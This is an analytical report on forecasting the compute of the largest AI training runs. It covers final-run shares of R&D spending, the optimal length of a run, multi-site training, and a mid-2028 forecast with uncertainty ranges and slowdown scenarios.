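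Most R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that developers never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI's share is based on press reports and an Epoch estimate that about $500 million of its $5 billion R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final runs. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

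Denain and Wu estimated the cost of Z.ai's and MiniMax's final runs from training compute. They divided each model's FLOP by the speed its chips probably achieved, assuming 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining, and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, would take 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilization and cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Across their ranges for utilization and price, the cost could range from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

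The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's spending on final training runs. Hailuo 02's cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending to 12.2%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. The article also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage cost more.

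All of these shares are in dollars. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose final runs take 10% of the spending and reach 40% utilization, while everything else averages 20% utilization. Final runs then account for 0.10 × 0.40 ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 18% of the FLOP.

Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of how much room one developer has to grow. The recent figures in the table below are for OpenAI, and the upper limits are deliberately generous assumptions.

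| Share | Recent estimate | Assumed upper limit | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of installed capacity | 11% | 40% | 3.6x |
| R&D share of the developer's compute | 50% | 70% | 1.4x |
| Final runs' share of R&D compute | 10% | 50% | 5x |
| Final runs' share of installed capacity | 0.55% | 14% | 25x |

The starting value of 0.55% is close to the 0.75% calculated for Grok 4, although the two figures come from different companies and methods. If the share doubles every year, a 25-fold increase takes about 4.7 years. The share would stop growing in less than three years if the developer still reached 40% of the world's capacity but kept half its compute for inference and raised final runs to only 20% of R&D compute.

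Demand for inference makes the middle row especially doubtful. Axios reported in April 2026 that demand for compute exceeded what companies were buying, and Epoch estimated that GPU rental prices rose about 30% that year. A developer that moves chips from serving customers to training gives up revenue it could use to rent more chips. Cutting experiments is also risky, because developers use them to decide what to put into the final run.

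### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

In 2025 OpenAI's capacity grew rapidly while the training compute of its main model fell. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. Epoch thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

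The main reason was a change in training methods. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a developer spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million and still spends $2 million on post-training, so the final run costs $22 million instead of $202 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

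OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch argues that this would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than the company could spare while Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The same article says GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. That is about twice Grok 4's total training compute.

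Other developers made similar choices. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5x a year would have produced a 56-fold increase over that period. The 5x trend describes the models trained with the most compute, which were often not the best. An accurate forecast of the largest training run can therefore be a poor guide to how much compute is used to train the leading products.

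Epoch expected the drop to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and any further increase would noticeably raise the total. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capabilities index in September 2026, but Epoch's data don't yet include the model's training compute.

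### How long a run should last

Longer runs have raised training compute by about 1.4x a year, but developers lose something by starting early. A run that starts sooner gets more time on the chips, but it relies on older hardware and methods. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, and the developer wants the best model by a fixed date. A run of length L then achieves

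effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL),

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3x as efficient each year and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35x. This gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At that point, starting a month earlier adds about 12% to the training time but costs about the same in missed progress.

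Epoch's 90% range for the limit on training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep lengthening at the same rate, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, the limit would be about 12 months. Faster chip progress makes little difference. Raising hardware growth to 1.49x lowers the limit to 8.0 months.

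The calculation treats the developer's methods as fixed once the run begins. A developer that can improve them partway through loses less by starting early, so it could sensibly train for longer. Epoch already allows for similar changes in hardware. It previously found that rising budgets also favoured short runs, but it now thinks developers can add new chips to a run in progress.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5x a year to about 3.6x (5 ÷ 1.4). Over three years, it would grow 45-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips in each run, but they would then use up their share of the chip supply sooner.

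### One site or several

Training runs that use more chips need more data-centre space. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The trend is based on only ten record-holding observations, and when Epoch varied the data within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x. Growth is also uneven. Colossus 2, currently the largest site, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Two sites with about 3.5 million or more should then open within a few months of each other.

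A training run using all of Colossus 2 at 30% of its 8-bit peak for 8.6 months would perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times Grok 4's total. If the record grows 5x a year from Grok 4's total, it will reach that level in late 2027, around the time the larger sites open. But SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so one run may not get all of it. A run using half the site for three months would perform 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the record that the 5x trend implies for October 2026.

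Developers can get around the limit of a single site by connecting several. OpenAI did something like this for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said no single cluster had enough compute and the company had to train across several (quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*), but he didn't say how far apart they were. Epoch considers training across separate campuses uncommon and says developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

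Training one model across distant sites is difficult because chips must repeatedly combine the corrections they calculate for the model's parameters during pretraining, and connections between sites carry data more slowly than those inside one building. A larger system also has more parts that can fail. The possible gain is also limited. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest site had about 470,000 of the company's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Joining every site it used would have given it at most 2.5 times as much capacity for one run and left no chips for customers or experiments.

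### When inference is part of training

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say which chips are training a model, because a chip performs the same operations whether it generates an answer for a customer or for the developer to score during training. Chips bought for inference can therefore add to training compute.

This matters because generation takes much more chip time than its share of the FLOP suggests. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every answer. But chips reach a much lower utilization when they generate text. With 8% utilization for generation and 40% for updates, the time needed per token is in the ratio

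2 ÷ 0.08 : 6 ÷ 0.40 = 25 : 15,

so generation takes 63% of the chip time. If the developer moves generation to inference chips, the original chips can do 2.7 times as many updates. It would need about 1.7 equally fast inference chips for each training chip to keep them supplied with answers.

A developer could use its own inference chips for training when customer demand is low. Epoch notes that developers may not control the chips a cloud partner uses to serve their models, and so can't move that capacity to research. Microsoft's servers for OpenAI models, for example, may have added up to about 25% to OpenAI's capacity in 2025, but OpenAI couldn't necessarily train on them.

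Spreading generation over several sites should also be easier than spreading pretraining. The sites that generate answers can work separately, sending back text and receiving updated parameters only from time to time. A run could then use far more chips than the largest data centre holds, and an estimate based on that one site would be too low.

The boundaries are also unclear when one model produces training data for another. Denain and Wu count synthetic data generation as R&D outside the final run, while the European Commission counts it towards training compute if the data are not publicly accessible. Epoch also asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated data for it. If OpenAI used a larger model in this way, including that compute could make GPT-5 look much more like its predecessors. A developer's reported training compute therefore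 depends partly on the definition used.

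## How should a forecaster adjust?

People have used or proposed four main ways to predict the compute of the largest training run, and the spread of new chip designs affects each differently.

| Method | Data it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in training compute | Dated estimates for past models | It gives no warning when a source of growth runs out |
| Multiply separate factors | Budget, price-performance, run length, utilization | Errors multiply, and the budget is hard to predict |
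| Start from physical supply | Chip area, memory or power, the run's share of it, run length, utilization | The share is mostly a guess |
| Model each class of chip separately | Performance, price and utilization for each class, and how many of each developers will buy | It has more unknowns than the data can settle |

### Extending the trend

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year, with a range of 4x to 6x. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, three more years of that growth would bring training compute to 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028, with a range of 3.2 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^29. At the slower 4.4x a year that Epoch AI finds for all notable models since 2010, it would reach 4.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

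This method uses no chip data, so new designs can't distort the calculation. But the result depends on which past period the forecaster extends. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the slowdown around 2018 isn't robust. The date and the growth rates change with where the analyst puts the break, whether they keep outliers, and whether they let the trend line jump at the break.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a test of this approach. Epoch fitted the trend to data up to 2022, predicted how many new models would exceed each of four compute thresholds in 2024, and was off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. The test shows that forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look, but it counts models, so it provides little evidence about errors in predicting the size of the largest training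 run.

### Multiplying the factors

Epoch AI's main forecast in the same report multiplies the hardware cost of the largest run by price-performance and run length. It starts with an H100 that costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the server and network, and runs at 20% to 60% utilization. It assumes that peak performance grows 1.3x to 1.6x a year and the price of a chip 1.0x to 1.2x. Runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year. The forecast also allows ten months between a chip's release and the publication of models trained on it, which is the average delay for Nvidia's P100, V100, A100 and H100.

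Splitting the compute trend into factors lets a forecaster change one assumption at a time, but the factors don't necessarily provide independent evidence. Epoch calculated its growth rate for spending, about 3x a year, from the trends in training compute, price-performance and run length, so combining the factors necessarily reproduces the compute trend.

The budget is also the least certain input. Epoch says investment in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for hardware and run length. Its low and high scenarios for the largest cluster, $30 billion and $1 trillion, differ by only a factor of 33, but that is still several times the uncertainty in the hardware.

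### Starting from supply

A supply forecast starts with what the industry can build:

C = chip area × peak FLOP/s per unit of area × share used in the run × seconds × utilization

A forecaster can replace chip area with the supply of memory or electricity, and performance per unit of area with performance per gigabyte or per watt. The supply of factories and power stations changes slowly, so it is easier to predict a few years ahead than a company's budget.

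Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used a version of this method. They expected the total compute used for AI to grow 4.1x a year, a weighted average of 3.4x from Dean's forecast and 6.3x from past growth in training compute. They allocated 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They assumed that the largest run would use between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. In Epoch's data, the largest model's share was 46% in 2020, 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2024, so past shares do little to narrow that tenfold range.

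The 90% intervals from Kumar and Manning's model contained every observed count of AI models above the thresholds from 2020 to 2023. This was an easy test, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023 and some of the intervals were wide. For 2023, the interval for AI models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP ran from 36 to 128, and the true count was 54.

The supply forecast is also lower than the compute trend. Even Kumar and Manning's 95th-percentile forecast was zero models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2027, and their median forecast was three by the end of 2028. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would pass 10^28 FLOP around May 2027. Much of the difference arises because they wrote before Grok 4 came out and started from a largest 2024 run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

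Supply figures may be most useful as a check on other methods. Epoch AI added up the electricity that its first draft implied for all training runs in 2030 and found the total too high. So it cut its median budget for the largest cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion, and its high budget from $2 trillion to $1 trillion.

New designs could raise these ceilings. A chip that keeps its data in SRAM doesn't need HBM, so a shortage of HBM wouldn't limit its production. A chip that computes inside its memory, as d-Matrix's does, might perform more operations per watt than Nvidia's chips, in which case a forecast that converts power into compute at Nvidia's efficiency would be too low. These designs would affect training compute only if developers can train on them.

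### A separate model for each class of chip

Critics of peak FLOP/s want forecasters to model each class of chip separately instead of fitting one trend to all of them. For each class, such as GPUs, wafer-scale processors or SRAM-based chips, forecasters would record what currently limits the design, the process of designing and manufacturing it, and its use in data centres. They would then model how fast the class could grow if engineers removed a given bottleneck. For Cerebras, one bottleneck is how many wafer-sized processors TSMC can make. For Groq, bottlenecks include the density and cost of SRAM and the number of chips needed to hold a large model. For GPUs, the critics consider low utilization the main constraint.

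The profiles would also cover improvements that can't be read off a chip's data sheet in advance. Nvidia's Bill Dally said in 2026 that adapting the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. If tools like this shorten the whole design process, small companies could afford to try more unusual designs. But they would still have to wait for a factory to make the chips, and the chips would still need software.

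To forecast training compute, the class models have to come back together in one sum:

C = seconds × the sum, over all classes, of spending × price-performance × utilization

Adoption is the hardest part to forecast. Suppose a new class of chip delivers three times as much training compute per dollar as GPUs. If a developer moves 5% of a training run's budget from GPUs to these chips, the run's total compute rises by 10%. If the developer moves half the budget, the total doubles. Knowing the chips' bottlenecks in detail helps only if it helps predict how much of their budgets developers will spend on them.

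A bigger objection is that separate models multiply the number of uncertain parameters. With six classes and four uncertain inputs for each, a forecaster must estimate 24 numbers instead of four. Most of the unconventional classes have no data on frontier training, so many of the 24 would be guesses. The errors wouldn't reliably cancel, because most of the chips come from the same manufacturer. The critics proposed their framework while still developing it and had no finished forecast to test.

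They also concede that GPUs will probably remain dominant until 2028 and that extending current trends may not cause large errors before then. A three-year forecast probably needs only two classes. One would contain every chip built around matrix units and HBM, including TPUs and Trainium, and the other would contain everything else, with a share of frontier training close to zero. A forecaster can model a design separately once a developer trains something large on it.

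### A forecast for mid-2028

A worked example shows how much each of these choices matters. It starts with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 and uses rounded versions of Epoch's growth rates since 2018: 1.4x a year for chip speed, 1.7x for the number of chips and 1.5x for run length. After three years,

5 × 10^26 × 1.4³ × 1.7³ × 1.5³ ≈ 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP.

| Case | Growth over three years | Largest run in mid-2028, FLOP |
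|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 45x | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 13x | 6.7 × 10^27 |
| Runs stop getting longer, and lower precision doubles chip speed once | 27x | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Runs stop getting longer, and a new design halves utilization | 6.7x | 3.4 × 10^27 |
| Runs stop getting longer, and developers stop adding chips | 2.7x | 1.4 × 10^27 |

The number of chips changes the forecast by a factor of 4.9 and run length by a factor of 3.4, while the switch to lower precision and the loss of utilization each change it by a factor of 2. A new chip design would matter as much as run length only if it cut utilization from 40% to 12%.

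Even a halving is probably too pessimistic for a developer that chooses its chips freely. The developer would have little reason to accept half the utilization unless the new chip were cheaper. If the chip cost half as much for the same peak speed, it could buy twice as many and get the same training compute. If the new design supplied only a fifth of a run's peak capacity, halving its utilization would reduce the run's training compute by 10%.

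The forecast that assumes all three trends continue is too high for another reason. If training runs start at 100 days and their length grows 1.5x a year, they would last 338 days by mid-2028. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Capping runs at nine months limits their growth to 2.7x, which lowers the forecast to 1.8 × 10^28.

Developers could probably find the chips for such a run. Performing 1.8 × 10^28 operations in nine months takes about 2 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch expects sites with around 3.5 million to open from the second half of 2027, though the run would have to start that autumn to finish by mid-2028. If the world's supply of chips grows 2.5x a year and the largest run keeps the same share of it, training compute reaches 7.8 × 10^27 operations, close to the case with fixed run length. To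 reach 1.8 × 10^28, the run's share would have to rise from about 0.75% to 1.7%.

Extending the 5x trend gave 6.3 × 10^28, nearly three times the highest figure in the table. The three factors multiply to only 3.6x a year, partly because Epoch measured them over a different period and the product of their medians doesn't quite match the growth in compute. A forecaster should treat that gap as a sign of how uncertain the methods are.

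### Turning the inputs into ranges

The table below replaces the single growth rate for each factor with an 80% range, because a single rate hides most of the uncertainty. The ranges are illustrative judgments informed by the evidence so far.

| Input | 80% range | Factor either side of the median | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting compute | Half to double the estimate | 2.0 | 26% |
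| Chip speed in a fixed format | 1.3x to 1.5x a year | 1.2 | 2% |
| Number of chips | 1.3x to 2.2x a year | 2.2 | 33% |
| Run length | 1x to 2.7x in total | 1.6 | 13% |
| Number format and utilization combined | 0.5x to 2x in total | 2.0 | 26% |

If the inputs are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, a forecaster can combine their ranges by taking the natural logarithm of each factor in the third column, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. This gives 1.37, so the combined factor is e^1.37, or about 3.9. The median forecast is 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, and the 80% range runs from 2.7 × 10^27 to 4.3 × 10^28.

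Knowing the future speed of chips exactly would barely narrow that range, because chip speed contributes only 2% of the variance. Knowing how many chips developers will use would reduce the factor of 3.9 to about 3.1.

Some inputs don't fit a bell curve. A move to 4-bit training, for example, either happens by 2028 or doesn't, so it is better to give it a probability. A computer can then draw a value for every input, multiply the values, repeat this 10,000 times and report the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results.

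A simulation can also link the inputs. A boom in AI investment could bring more chips and faster adoption of new formats, which would widen the range. A developer short of chips might run them for longer, which would narrow it. The result would be 6 × 10^26 FLOP, barely above Grok 4's training compute, if every input in the table were at its low end, and 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP if every input were at its high end.

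The 80% range leaves out the 6.3 × 10^28 that the 5x trend implies. A forecaster who takes both methods seriously could draw half the samples from each, which would raise the upper end of the range.

### If spending stops rising

Over a longer period, the main question is what happens when developers can no longer increase their budgets. Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that growth in training compute would then fall to the rate at which price-performance improves, about 1.4x a year.

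Nesov compares the computers used for training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The Abilene system would be about 160 times as fast, an increase of 3.55x a year. It would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and the cost of the largest system was rising 2.35x a year. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He finds $140 billion barely plausible and thinks nobody will pay $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then.

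Training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4x a year, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Commenters accepted much of this but thought growth might not fall so far. One pointed out that Nvidia's margins could mostly disappear, which would cut the cost of a data centre full of its GPUs by 30% to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving happens only once. It would buy 2.5 times as much computation, which is less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year.

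Another commenter, whose growth rates match those in Dean's forecast, started from supply instead. He expected chip production to keep growing 1.3x a year and performance per unit of area 1.2x, for a total of 1.56x. Nesov's method would give almost the same result, 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54x, if spending on the largest system rose by just 10% a year.

The slowdown could also come earlier or be deeper, with growth falling below Nesov's 1.4x. A commenter expected AI to reach the limits of chip factory capacity around 2028, however much investors were willing to pay. Price-performance could also improve more slowly once spending levels off, because chip companies fund research from their sales.

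Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a slowdown before the money runs out. It estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand GPUs almost immediately, but a large data centre takes one to three years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors who want to see a return before paying for the next expansion have to wait longer each time. In Epoch's example, these delays push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

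Epoch applies this mainly to a developer's total compute. It notes that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if they used a larger share of that compute. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a site of that size normally takes one to two years.

Spending showed little sign of slowing in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of the institute's work, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, up from $433 million in 2023. This is consistent with Nesov's expectation that funding would keep rising until about 2028.

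Whether growth slows affects a long forecast far more than the exact growth rate after a slowdown. Suppose the largest run reaches 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028. After three more years, it would reach about 10^30 FLOP at 3.6x a year, but only 6.2 × 10^28 at 1.4x or 8.6 × 10^28 at the commenter's 1.56x.

A slowdown would also make chip trends better predictors of training compute. With budgets flat and run length at its limit, better hardware would be the main source of growth, much as it was before 2010. Errors in estimating the hardware trend would then matter more. Over ten years, price-performance growth of 1.33x a year multiplies compute by 17, while growth of 1.49x a year multiplies it by 54.

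### Rules for using the data

A forecaster should measure chip speed in one number format. A GB300's peak speed at 8 bits is five times an H100's at 16 bits, but only a factor of 2.5 comes from the newer chip. The other factor of 2 comes from halving the bits. The forecast should include that doubling as a separate, one-time gain, starting when developers can train in the new format. Epoch AI's range of 1.3x to 1.6x for chip performance already allows for moves to 8 and 4 bits, so adding another doubling to that range would count the gain twice.

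A forecaster should use the speed that chips achieve in training wherever it has been measured. A utilization figure is most useful if it comes from the same stage of training and a similar kind of model, because both can affect utilization more than the brand of chip does. Without a measurement, Epoch's 20% to 60% is a reasonable range, and the forecast should reflect the full threefold uncertainty.

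A forecaster estimating how fast chips improve should hold the product mix constant, so that a switch between products doesn't look like a faster trend. The forecaster can measure the improvement from one generation to the next, and then make a separate assumption about when developers will switch products.

A forecaster should treat training capacity and inference capacity separately. Pretraining forecasts should use the growth in 8-bit computing capacity rather than the faster growth in Epoch AI's measure of inference capacity. For reinforcement learning, the forecaster needs to know how the developer divides its chip time between generating answers and updating the model.

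Finally, a forecaster should widen the range as the forecast gets longer. Errors in annual growth rates compound, so an uncertainty of a factor of 2.2 either way in the number of chips after three years becomes a factor of 4.8 after six. If the other inputs from the example are treated the same way and the one-time effects stay unchanged, the overall uncertainty grows from a factor of 3.9 either way to about 7. These figures hold only if growth continues at a steady rate, so a forecast past 2028 should include a separate chance that spending levels off.

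### What should change the forecast

A frontier training run on an unconventional chip would be the clearest reason to abandon a single hardware trend. If a developer documented a main training run above 10^26 FLOP on Cerebras's processors, for example, the forecaster would need a separate price, utilization and growth rate for that class of chip. Large purchases of such chips for inference would be much weaker evidence. A report of pretraining utilization below 20% or above 60% on any widely used chip would also justify a change, once the forecaster had checked which number format the percentage refers to.

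Stable 4-bit pretraining at frontier scale would justify a one-time increase in projected training compute of up to a factor of two over 8-bit training. A new chip with higher peak 4-bit throughput wouldn't justify that increase by itself.

A forecaster should watch the leading developers' compute budgets. If their growth fell from 3x or 4x a year to below 2x, the forecaster would have to lower the forecast for the number of chips, probably before the slowdown showed up in published models. Another early sign would be if nobody had started building training sites of around 5 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028. One weak quarter of chip sales is weaker evidence, because it might only reflect a lull between chip generations. Once Nvidia's Rubin chips were in full production, several quarters of sales growth below 2x a year would be stronger evidence.

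Demand for inference could also limit the size of training runs even as total spending kept rising. *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 Epoch estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If developers responded by moving chips from research to serving customers, the share left for the largest run would shrink.

New compute estimates are the most direct test of the forecast, though the lack of an estimate for a run is not evidence that the run was small. The worked example implies that the largest training run will have used about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and 6.4 × 10^27 by mid-2027. If reliable estimates showed that no run had passed 2 × 10^27 by mid-2027, growth since Grok 4 would have averaged less than 2x a year, and the forecast for 2028 would need a large cut.
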